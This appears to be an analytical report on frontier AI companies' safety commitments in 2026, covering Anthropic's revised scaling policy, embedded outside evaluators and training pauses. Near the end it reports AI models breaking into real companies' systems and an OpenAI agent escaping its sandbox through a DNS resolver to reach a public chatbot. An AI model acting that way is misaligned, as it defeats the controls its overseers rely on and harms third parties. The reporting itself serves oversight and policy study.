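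Two new kinds of document are supposed to replace the pressure that came from a possible pause. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals that Anthropic considers ambitious but achievable, and the company publicly grades its progress on them. Every three to six months, Anthropic also publishes a Risk Report, in which it assesses the danger from its models, including some it uses only internally, and explains why it thinks the benefits justify the risks. If Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models are dangerous anyway, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report.

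*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a GovAI analysis by Williams and Freund, says this reverses the starting point. Anthropic used to begin with strong safeguards and could weaken them if competitors had weaker ones. It now begins with weaker future safeguards and will strengthen them if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead. It did not weaken its existing safeguards, and it promises to maintain at least its ASL-3 protections for models that need them.

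A conditional form of the pause remains in an appendix. If Anthropic has, or will soon have, a model that can automate AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay as long as necessary to show that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. It may stop delaying once it no longer has a significant lead. If every competitor that has, or will soon have, such a model can make a strong case that its model is safe, Anthropic will also delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

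The word "all" means that one careless competitor near the frontier is enough to release Anthropic from the second promise, even if the others are careful.

### The promise to match better safeguards

Anthropic also promised, for today's models, to make "a significant effort" to match or exceed a competitor's safeguard if it has strong evidence that the safeguard is significantly better, and if Anthropic could introduce something as good at similar or lower cost. It will not necessarily delay a model in the meantime.

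Anthropic has promised to try to keep up with a company that has stronger safeguards, which turns the race to the top into a written rule with Anthropic as the follower. The promise could make other companies slightly more willing to lead. A rival considering an expensive safeguard may fear losing customers to Claude, and it has less to fear if it expects Anthropic to adopt the safeguard too. OpenAI's competitor clause, by contrast, only requires OpenAI to do better than the company with the weaker safeguards.

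The conditions leave Anthropic a lot of discretion, though. Companies rarely publish enough about their internal safeguards to provide strong evidence, and Anthropic decides for itself what counts as a similar cost. In the case of OpenAI's expensive new monitoring, Anthropic would first have to conclude that the monitoring was significantly better than its own, and an outsider could not easily check that judgment.

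Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3, expects the commitments about competitors to have little effect, good or bad. He sees them mainly as a statement of intentions, because Anthropic often cannot know how capable its rivals' unreleased models are or how well the rivals protect them.

### Why Anthropic changed the policy

Anthropic said publicly that it dropped the commitment because its tests had given ambiguous results, the political climate had turned against strong regulation, and some future safeguards were beyond what any company could provide alone. Its central argument was that the danger to society depends on what every developer does. If Anthropic paused while others went ahead, it argued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic would no longer be able to do useful safety research. It conceded that "this situation has not yet arisen", but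 thought it likely enough to prepare for.

Karnofsky puts more weight on the old policy's effects inside the company. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that its models would reach the next thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to protect the models from state hackers by then, except by pausing, perhaps for years, or by restricting their use so severely that the effect would be much the same. Staff could gamble on long shots, or make gradual improvements and hope the requirement would not apply soon.

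He also felt enormous pressure to conclude that a model was below a threshold. Crossing one could force Anthropic to stop, which would badly damage the company and, in his view, do little for the public. He does not think Anthropic made any unreasonable judgments because of this pressure, but he wanted to remove it.

The record gives this account some support. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the lower of its two thresholds for AI research, but admitted that the decision needed "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later it abolished that threshold. A critic could instead conclude that Anthropic removed a rule shortly before it had to obey it. But Karnofsky had been pressing for the change since February 2025, so it cannot have been a reaction to that one model.

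### Later versions and the threshold reached in November

Anthropic revised the policy four times between April and July 2026. Version 3.1 made explicit that the company remained free to pause whenever it saw fit. Version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers. Version 3.3 narrowed the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July and still appears to be current in early December, requires Anthropic to disclose every redaction in a public report. It also lets the company show the unredacted report to as few as 200 employees, instead of all staff with regular clearance.

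Anthropic twice redefined the threshold for automated AI research. It is now met if Anthropic's models can replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It is also met if Anthropic observes or expects two years' normal AI progress in one year, plausibly because AI is doing much of the research, with even greater acceleration likely to follow. For example, if the effective scale of AI normally grows ninefold in a year, it would have to grow 81-fold (9 × 9). The July revision made clear that keeping progress steady does not count, even if progress would have slowed sharply without AI's help.

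On 10 November, Anthropic said it had met this threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes Anthropic's filing to investors, in which the company based the decision on its expectations of future models and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, Anthropic had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though the company was uncertain about this.

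Anthropic's November announcement that it had met the threshold is probably the best evidence for both sides of the argument about version 3. The threshold comes from the higher of the two old ones for AI research, which Karnofsky thought would have forced Anthropic to pause or slow down. With no automatic pause attached, the company was willing to say it had met the threshold, which is how Karnofsky hoped a less rigid policy would work. But the announcement also means that Anthropic withdrew the commitment less than nine months before it might have had to keep it. It is uncertain how far the old rule would have bound the company, because it was about models Anthropic already had and the 2024 competitor clause offered a way out.

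Anthropic could easily argue that its surviving promise to delay when in the lead does not apply now, though it might seem to. The promise requires clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a similar model, and OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published in September, includes building an automated AI researcher in the first of the company's three main goals.

### Why Karnofsky rejects the prisoner's dilemma

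Critics asked whether Anthropic was announcing that it would be the first to defect in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by acting selfishly but both do worse than if they had cooperated. Karnofsky replied that the race does not fit this model. He believes that some companies not far behind the frontier would see a unilateral pause as an opportunity rather than a warning, though he declined to name them.

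A rival in a prisoner's dilemma would also take advantage of a pause, so his argument needs a further step. The important question is whether the rival would rather have everyone hold back or everyone race. Here are some made-up payoffs for a rival of each kind, with higher numbers for outcomes it likes better:

| Outcome | Rival in a prisoner's dilemma | Eager rival |
|---|---|---|
| The rival races while Anthropic holds back | 4 | 4 |
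| Both hold back | 3 | 1 |
| Both race | 2 | 2 |
| The rival holds back while Anthropic races | 1 | 0 |

Each rival does better by racing, whatever Anthropic does. But the first rival prefers mutual restraint (a payoff of 3) to a race (2). It might accept an agreement it could verify, or match Anthropic's restraint if the two companies expected to face the same choice many times. The eager rival prefers a race (2) to mutual restraint (1). Anthropic can't reassure it by holding back, because it wasn't racing out of fear of Anthropic.

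If Karnofsky is right, leading by example can spread safeguards but won't persuade an eager rival to pause. The rival may copy a filter that uses 1% of its computing power, especially if customers or recruits have started to expect one. If another company pauses, though, the rival may use the time to catch up. Karnofsky now expects companies to compete over the visible parts of good practice, such as the quality of a published Risk Report, but expects little from competition over the wording of their policies. Governments would have to require anything more burdensome.

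Anthropic still includes "example-setting" among the ways it hopes to promote its recommendations to the industry. But it has no example to offer for the most demanding ones, because it won't commit to following them alone.

Karnofsky's argument is hard to test without the names of the companies. At least in public, OpenAI looks more like the first kind of rival. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for "collective action among frontier labs", together with government intervention, so that safety keeps pace with AI's abilities. A company gives up nothing by supporting collective restraint until somebody agrees to it, but an eager rival would have less reason to ask for it. Karnofsky thinks a unilateral pause could be right in some future circumstances, but that nobody can define them well enough in advance to make a promise.

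### The charge that Anthropic broke its word

Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic broke promises that people had relied on. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he gives the company credit for admitting this before it had to release a model that violated the old policy. He also accepts that keeping a bad promise might have been worse. But he argues that a good reason for breaking a promise doesn't remove the consequences, and that governments and other companies will now find it harder to trust Anthropic when it offers to cooperate.

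Anthropic had always reserved the right to amend the RSP. The dispute is about how its staff described the policy. A critic complained in an online discussion that the RSP did not make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and quoted the commitment. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, says that employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Hubinger has since said that he was describing the policy's conditions, not promising that they would never change.

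Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an academic who works on AI risk, made a more serious complaint. He said Anthropic had used the commitment's apparent firmness to dismiss critics, to recruit people who cared about safety, and to argue for voluntary commitments when governments were more willing to regulate. If he is right about recruitment, that complicates Amodei's account of the race to the top, because the practices that drew candidates to Anthropic may have included a promise it later withdrew.

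Anthropic's employees have given different answers. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, denied that it had made a U-turn and said that it "wouldn't actually help anyone" for Anthropic to stop training models. Sam Bowman said Anthropic had misjudged what the political environment would be by now and was looking for commitments with more leverage. Drake Thomas, who conceded the most, thought that much of the 2023 text, and many statements by employees, himself included, had made the commitments sound far firmer than they were, and that this showed poor judgment. He agreed that the RSP had played some part in recruitment, but said the voluntary commitments had been meant to make regulation more likely. He thought the new policy was better but felt "something like mourning" for the spirit of the first one.

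Karnofsky says Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. He thinks people should judge a revision by whether it improves the policy, without assuming that any loosening is dishonourable. That approach is sensible for a safety manual, but it is less helpful to a competitor deciding whether to rely on Anthropic's word, because a commitment is useful only if it holds when the company would prefer to do something else.

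Kaplan also said that if all of Anthropic's competitors were openly doing the right thing, Anthropic was committed to doing as well or better. Mowshowitz answered that reality "does not grade on a curve", and that Anthropic should describe such plans as intentions. He added that if Anthropic ever paused for a long time at significant cost, he would publicly admit he had been wrong about the company. Anthropic's delay of a training run in November 2026 is an obvious candidate for such a pause.

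### GovAI's mixed verdict

Williams and Freund disliked the change at first and became more positive after studying it. They still think it makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Releasing a dangerous model in breach of a pause commitment would have brought public scrutiny and perhaps government action, and a pause would have been a credible warning. A report that concludes the risk is too high but defends the release anyway would attract much less attention. They worry less about this than some critics because they never thought Anthropic was likely to pause.

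Chris Painter of METR also worried that without a fixed point at which a company must stop, danger may grow so gradually that no single moment causes alarm.

In GovAI's view, Anthropic could keep the commitment and fall behind, keep it and eventually use the competitor clause, or drop it and explain why. Williams and Freund prefer the third option, partly because the competitor clause would have tempted Anthropic to understate how much risk it was adding. Karnofsky considered a version of the second, leaving the old policy in place until Anthropic had to invoke the clause. He thought this was defensible, but feared that staff would be working to two incompatible plans and that a last-minute change would look worse to other developers.

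Williams and Freund also think Anthropic could have promised more on its own. It could have set minimum staffing for its safety goals, or required the board to approve the release of models above a certain level of ability. They argue that if the problem is one of collective action, Anthropic ought to campaign harder for regulation. Amodei did more of this later in the year. In his November essay, he proposed principles for AI legislation and wrote of developers being "willing (or required)" to hold back a model when something looks wrong.

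Their remaining complaint is that Anthropic sets its own goals, grades its own progress and decides what to redact. The results so far are respectable. By April 2026 it had met two fairly modest Roadmap goals, launching some security research projects and writing an internal report on data retention. A harder goal was to build an automated system that finds jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty combined. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it achieved this on 6 October, almost three months early, though it had been only moderately confident of succeeding.

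The Risk Reports are detailed. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) divides its argument about misaligned models into eight claims, discusses where they might fail, and includes a review by Claude. Outsiders have also begun to check the reports. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but says those models might plausibly have crossed the company's early-warning threshold already. Anthropic's policy did not yet require this review, so the company did more here than it had promised.

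### Leaders who cut back

Leaders in Gächter and Renner's public goods games also cut back after their followers gave less than they did. Suppose followers always give 79% of what the leader gives, the average in Eichenseer's meta-analysis, and the leader matches what followers gave in the previous round. A leader who starts by giving 20 tokens gives 15.8 in the second round, 12.5 in the third and 9.9 in the fourth.

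Like followers in the laboratory experiments, Anthropic's rivals had committed to less than the leader. OpenAI set a higher threshold for stopping, and Google DeepMind allowed itself to respond to a warning with more tests. But leaders in the laboratory cut back after making a contribution that others failed to match. Anthropic never paused under the RSP, and by its own account it withdrew the promise to do so before the situation it feared had arisen. It also kept the safeguards it already had in place.

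The comparison therefore suggests that rivals that modeled their promises on Anthropic's would have weakened them after February 2026, but those that followed its conduct would have had no new reason to drop a filter or cut back on security.

### What rivals did after February 2026

Williams and Freund feared that other companies would use Anthropic's change as an excuse to lower their own commitments without adding anything in return. Two companies did weaken some of their commitments. In April, six weeks after Anthropic's announcement, Meta replaced its instruction to stop developing a critical model with one to develop it with safeguards, and in June xAI dropped its two numerical limits. But six weeks is a short time to rewrite a framework, and Meta's new one was stricter in most other ways. xAI had been rewriting its own to satisfy California and the EU. Neither company appears to have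 given Anthropic's decision as a reason.

Google DeepMind moved the other way in April, adding lower thresholds and recommending stronger security.

OpenAI's conduct is the strongest evidence against the fear of a general retreat. In August 2026, after the Hugging Face breach and early warnings about Astra, it paused its reinforcement learning for deployment for two weeks and put its largest planned run of that kind on hold. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) also reports that a significant number of Astra and cybersecurity research projects would stay paused until they met a tougher security standard. There is no sign that OpenAI looked for a way to use its competitor clause instead.

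Six months after Anthropic argued that pausing alone would help nobody, its closest rival, OpenAI, had paused some of its work alone. OpenAI was responding to an accident and to its own test results, not following Anthropic. Its decision suggests that a company can bear a limited pause when the danger comes from its own models and is hard to deny. Karnofsky had in mind stopping for years to build defences against state hackers, which would be a far greater burden.

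OpenAI has since made an argument much like Anthropic's. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted news summary, describes a proposal for common thresholds at which every developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before going further. OpenAI reasons that a company that holds back alone can fall behind, and that each could decide more easily if it knew what its rivals had to do. The proposal leaves open where the first threshold would be and how a company would pass it.

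Rivals have adopted little of what Anthropic offered in place of the pause. Meta promised in April to publish a safety report with each major release, and OpenAI's proposed safety documentation for training runs would partly overlap with a Risk Report. Both resemble Anthropic's reports only loosely, and Williams and Freund point out that California and the EU already expect companies to give regulators much of the same information. OpenAI has also asked governments to support independent assessments, which falls short of promising to publish an outsider's review of its own. None of Anthropic's main competitors appears to have published anything like the Roadmap or promised to match another company's better safeguards.

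## Outside evaluators with employee-like access

Rivals responded much more quickly in September 2026, when Amodei promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic. Within nine hours, leading figures at three competing developers publicly backed the idea, and one of them, OpenAI's Sam Altman, promised to do the same. Two months later, OpenAI announced its first evaluators, on much narrower terms.

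An embedded evaluator is an independent assessor who works inside a developer with employee-like access. Until recently, outsiders mostly tested a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models secretly work against their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing then is too late. Some of the most serious dangers may arise while a company is using a model internally, and many depend on the company's monitoring and procedures as much as on the model. Models can also sometimes recognise a test, so good behaviour during testing is less reassuring. According to Apollo, tests of the final model could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face breach, which arose much earlier in development.

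### One pledge and four replies

Amodei made his promise in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay that also proposed slowing AI development. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes the passage. Amodei wanted each frontier developer to give a team of outsiders, such as METR, "ongoing, employee-like access". They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trained them. He compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. He wrote that Anthropic was "unilaterally committing to this step now".

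The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) links to posts on X by Amodei and four other technology leaders. Each post's ID number encodes when it was posted.

| Time (UTC) | Who | What he offered |
|---|---|---|
| 12 September, 14:01 | Dario Amodei, Anthropic | A unilateral pledge, starting now |
| 12 September, 15:01 | Elon Musk, xAI | Support for embedding evaluators |
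| 12 September, 16:30 | Sam Altman, OpenAI | A pledge of "employee-like access" |
| 12 September, 23:00 | Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | Support for embedding evaluators |
| 13 September, 19:36 | Satya Nadella, Microsoft | Support for embedding evaluators |

Altman's reply is the clearest pledge of the four. The letter's signatories describe all five posts only as calls for embedding evaluators, and a leader can call for that without committing his own company to it. GovAI went further in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published on 21 September, and wrote that chief executives "have committed to hosting" such assessments, but the paper's summary doesn't name them. Hassabis's support was also less binding on Google than it would have been a few months earlier, because he had since become Google DeepMind's chair, as Transformer reported in *A secret AI framework won't work*.

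The timing is much better evidence of influence than anything from 2023. Altman answered Amodei within two and a half hours and made the same unusual promise in the same words. Unless the two companies had discussed it beforehand, OpenAI is very unlikely to have had a similar announcement ready by coincidence. But two and a half hours is very little time to decide who would see what, who could publish it, and what the lawyers would allow.

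Pressure for outside scrutiny had been building all summer, and not only from Anthropic. On 14 July, Hassabis proposed an industry-funded standards body, overseen by the federal government, that would test models before release. Altman, Nadella and Musk praised the idea, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Anthropic's Jack Clark called it "excellent" and wrote that everyone at the frontier now agreed that third parties should test AI systems. The chief executives of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had all published similar proposals within five weeks, so none of them clearly led the others. On 27 July Amodei called for mandatory safety testing, according to the timeline in Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026).

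Disclosures followed that AI models had broken into real companies' systems. On 3 September, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026) called such behaviour "a warning shot to us all". Six days later, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reported a public resignation at Anthropic. Amodei therefore had reasons of his own to offer something, and OpenAI had even stronger ones because its models had caused the Hugging Face breach.

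### The White House accord

Seventeen days after the pledge, the companies gained another reason to admit outsiders. On 29 September, President Donald Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page document whose title uses Trump's preferred term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the executives as Amodei, Musk, Google's Sundar Pichai, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and NVIDIA's Jensen Huang, with no one from Microsoft.

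Under the accord, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, and stop it from hacking systems in unintended ways;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds;
- "an independent external auditor or evaluator" that also assesses whether they work;
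- an independent committee of the board that oversees the other three.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The accord creates no legal duty, but Trump told reporters that it was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

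The layer about outsiders is much weaker than what Amodei and Altman had promised. A company could plausibly satisfy it by hiring an audit firm to inspect its controls once a year, without giving any evaluator employee-like access. The four layers look like the usual internal checks, external audit and board oversight at a bank or other large company, so the drafters did not particularly need Anthropic's example. They may still have included outside evaluators partly because several of the signatories had just endorsed them.

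### What Anthropic has given METR and Accenture

On 18 September, before the accord, Anthropic named a surprising first embedded evaluator, the large consulting firm Accenture. Through its AI business, Faculty, Accenture would test models and safeguards and assess alignment. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this work.

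Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, points out that Anthropic will pay for the evaluation directly, although it said in the same announcement that pooled or government money would be better. Anthropic defends this by saying that neither source exists yet. That explains why Anthropic is paying, but not why it chose a major business partner.

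The METR arrangement is closer to what Amodei described. On 15 October, 33 days after the pledge, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. The six-member team has company equipment and workspace. Its access to internal tools and systems is almost the same as that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. Amodei had promised ongoing access, not a pilot. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic said it was also working with the biosecurity group SecureBio and was in early talks with other organisations, including Hugging Face.

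METR reaches its own conclusions, and Anthropic cannot veto publication, as Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. But Anthropic can require some redactions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

That power mattered almost immediately. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, examined how far AI is speeding up the company's own AI research. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the ground that it could help other developers go faster. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions and publish a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

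The redactions may be justified. If the evidence shows how to speed up AI research, publishing it could make the race more dangerous. The public has still gained an informed outsider's opinion, which is worth having, but readers can't check METR's reasoning on the most important points. METR itself wrote that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations.

### What OpenAI has given its four assessors

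OpenAI took its first step on 22 September, ten days after Altman's pledge and a week before the accord. It published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors, including time for the company to fix problems before anyone published them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*).

OpenAI announced the programme on 16 November, 65 days after the pledge, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The four assessors are Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each has a defined assignment and receives the access that OpenAI considers necessary for it.

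*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says **Apollo Research** planned to send six people to OpenAI for four months. They are investigating whether training rewards models for subverting their developers, whether tests can provoke models to do this, whether models have done it during internal use, and whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. For the first stage, OpenAI is providing selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but may not ask it to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable.

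Apollo cannot publish what it learns from talking to OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

METR intends to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures the company's own tests may have missed. METR can set its own priorities within that run, and has provisionally agreed to test OpenAI's monitoring systems again.

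**Transluce**, a non-profit research lab, has the shortest assignment, six weeks from early December. It is reviewing OpenAI's tests for problems such as deception and manipulation. It will see the raw reasoning of a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, but it cannot publish results about internal-only models. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce says this access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

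Its other terms are good. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI, which covers only computing, equipment and workspace. Transluce will publicly report what access it asked for and what OpenAI refused. The safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full, unredacted report, and Transluce can take complaints directly to that committee.

**Goodfire**, which studies the internal workings of AI models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs. It will publish some findings, but its main audience is OpenAI's researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also mentions a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion.

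### Why critics say OpenAI fell short

Mowshowitz welcomed the programme and thought all four organisations were good choices, but he concluded that it does not meet Altman's pledge. Researchers told NPR much the same. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that the assessors had very narrow access and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. If an employee OpenAI has not pre-approved approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. None of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

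Those two restrictions are probably the most damaging. An outsider who can only request specific records has to know what to ask for. Investigators often learn that there is something to ask about through employees' casual remarks and arguments.

By early December, Apollo was also complaining. Its head of research, Alex Meinke, said that OpenAI had treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Apollo had already said that the terms did not meet its standard for a credible embedded evaluation, which may be why it called the project a pilot "towards" one.

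OpenAI replied to NPR that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Lama Ahmad, who leads the programme, said the company was giving deep access to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models. Transluce and OpenAI plan a fuller assessment with broader access in early 2027, which offers some support for this defence.

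OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling its commitments under the White House accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. Mowshowitz finds it plausible that the programme satisfies the accord. He suspects that OpenAI is retreating from Altman's stronger pledge, though he hopes the pilots will lead to it. Anthropic, by contrast, cited both the accord and Amodei's pledge in October.

### Both companies against the evaluators' standards

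OpenAI is right that there is no agreed standard, but it had several proposals to choose from before November. More than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's letter of 18 September, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and a member of METR's policy staff. They wanted evaluators to be independent, come from several organisations with different expertise, publish their findings, be protected from retaliation, and have the same access as a company's highly privileged staff.

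GovAI's paper, published three days later, recommends continuous assessments with detailed public reports at least every quarter. The assessments should cover how a company monitors its AI agents, what those agents have permission to do, and whether its models are aligned. The paper also recommends a clear procedure for raising serious concerns. Apollo's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to confirm or refute specific safety claims by the developer. OpenAI's assignment for Apollo follows that design.

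| Proposed standard | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| The same access as senior risk staff | Close to it for METR | No, selected models, records and training runs |
| Continuous assessment | Promised | Not yet, with pilots of six weeks and four months |
| Several evaluators | METR, SecureBio and Accenture | Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| No other significant business with the company | Accenture fails | Transluce takes no payment; Goodfire is doubtful |
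| Narrow limits on redaction | No, for METR's November report | No, for Transluce |
| Direct contact with the board | Not part of the announced terms | Yes, for Transluce |

Anthropic is ahead on access, the main part of the pledge, but behind on the independence of its first evaluator. The letter's signatories asked companies to rely on evaluators with no other significant business with them, and Anthropic announced its Accenture deal the same day. In October, Anthropic itself listed independence as something evaluators need. Accenture is too large to depend on Anthropic's money, but it uses Claude heavily and so has an interest in Claude's reputation.

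Both companies also gave themselves more power to redact than the letter allows. The signatories would accept a time-limited process to protect intellectual property, privacy, security and public safety. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's November report. METR (2026) disclosed in August that OpenAI had the same right over an investigation that METR and another group, Redwood, carried out into the Hugging Face breach. In both cases METR could say whether important information was missing. OpenAI accepted these terms before Amodei's pledge, so the terms probably spread through METR's way of working rather than through Anthropic's example.

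Gyges doubts that METR can be a real check on Anthropic. He argues that METR has too few staff, that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has, and that it is too close to the company socially. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of them. Gyges thinks an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit.

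His objection to Amodei's banking comparison is hard to answer, because a bank cannot expel its government supervisor. His doubts about independence look a little weaker since November. METR said publicly that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. NPR reported that the assessment described Anthropic using AI to speed up model development significantly, that this raised concern in the field, and that some people are calling for new regulation. A captured evaluator would probably have been gentler. But METR has not yet had to publish something that would force Anthropic to withdraw a product, and only a conflict of that kind would show how secure its access is.

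### Google, Meta, xAI and Microsoft

Before the pledge, Google and Meta had already taken part in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenAI. In February and March 2026, the four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes the pilot and states that, except where noted, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

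Google, Meta and xAI have since signed the accord, which commits them to using an outside auditor or evaluator but not to embedding one. Microsoft has not signed, though Nadella has expressed support. It is unclear whether any of the four has given outsiders employee-like access since September.

### Whether Anthropic's example caused the change

OpenAI's September pledge and its November programme need separate explanations. Anthropic's example very probably prompted the pledge, given how quickly Altman replied and how closely he copied the wording. Making the pledge required almost nothing of OpenAI that day, and staying silent might have been embarrassing a few weeks after the disclosures about its models. A race to the top should work this way when the practice is easy to see and the burden comes later.

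The programme has possible causes besides Amodei's essay. OpenAI had worked with Apollo for some time and had let METR and Redwood investigate its breach in August. By late September, Apollo had been preparing to become an embedded evaluator for a couple of months, so the idea already existed before Amodei took it up. After the accord, OpenAI would have needed some kind of outside evaluator even without the essay.

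The accord cannot easily explain everything OpenAI did, though. OpenAI published its principles for assessors a week before the signing, although it may have known the accord was coming. It also brought assessors into its offices and called them "embedded", which the accord did not require. My best guess is that without Anthropic's pledge, OpenAI would still have expanded outside testing this autumn, but assessors would have done more of it from outside its offices.

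Anthropic's example also gave critics a standard for judging OpenAI. NPR's sources and Mowshowitz held the company to "employee-like access", a phrase Altman might never have used if Amodei had not used it first. The accord may have weakened that pressure by giving OpenAI a less demanding promise that it could say it was keeping. Government action can raise the minimum for companies that would otherwise do nothing, but it can also make it easier for a company that had promised more to do less.

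Comparing Microsoft and NVIDIA could eventually help separate the two causes. Nadella backed embedded evaluators but did not sign the accord, while Huang signed it but was not among the leaders whose posts the evaluators cited. If Microsoft gives outsiders broad access and NVIDIA settles for an ordinary audit, that would suggest the September exchange mattered more than the accord. The comparison would be imperfect because NVIDIA is mainly a chip maker and has less reason to admit such evaluators.

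## Delayed training runs and the cost of staying in front

A company that delays a model gives its rivals time, a different sacrifice from the privacy it gives up by admitting outside evaluators. In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its promise to make such delays, but on 30 November it postponed training its next model. OpenAI had already stopped part of its own training twice since July.

### OpenAI's two pauses

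OpenAI's first pause began in late July, after the Hugging Face breach, and lasted two weeks. Smaller training runs and evaluations continued, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks*. Altman wrote that the whole field would need shared safety standards but that OpenAI would "act unilaterally in the meantime", as ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) reported. Amodei's first essay on slowing down came out on 12 September, so it cannot have prompted this pause.

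*OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) describes the incident on 20 September that preceded the second pause. An agent that was supposed to have no internet access found that it could reach a DNS resolver, a service that looks up the numerical addresses of websites, and used it to send questions to a public chatbot. This did far less damage than the July attack, but the agent had got past stronger barriers that OpenAI had announced only a month earlier.

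On 25 September OpenAI said it had stopped training its most capable models. It also stopped evaluating them and running them with tools, according to Le Recul's *OpenAI suspend l'entraînement de ses modèles, puis en sort un nouveau* (2026). OpenAI then had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found, and resumed training on 1 October, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). That was six days after the announcement and eleven after the incident. The pause did not cover OpenAI's products. Four days after announcing it, the company released a new model that it rated critical for cyberattacks, according to Le Recul.

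OpenAI's own accidents are enough to explain both pauses without Anthropic's example. Political pressure was mixed. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, writes that lawmakers and technical experts were urging the companies to slow down, while President Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

### Anthropic's delay

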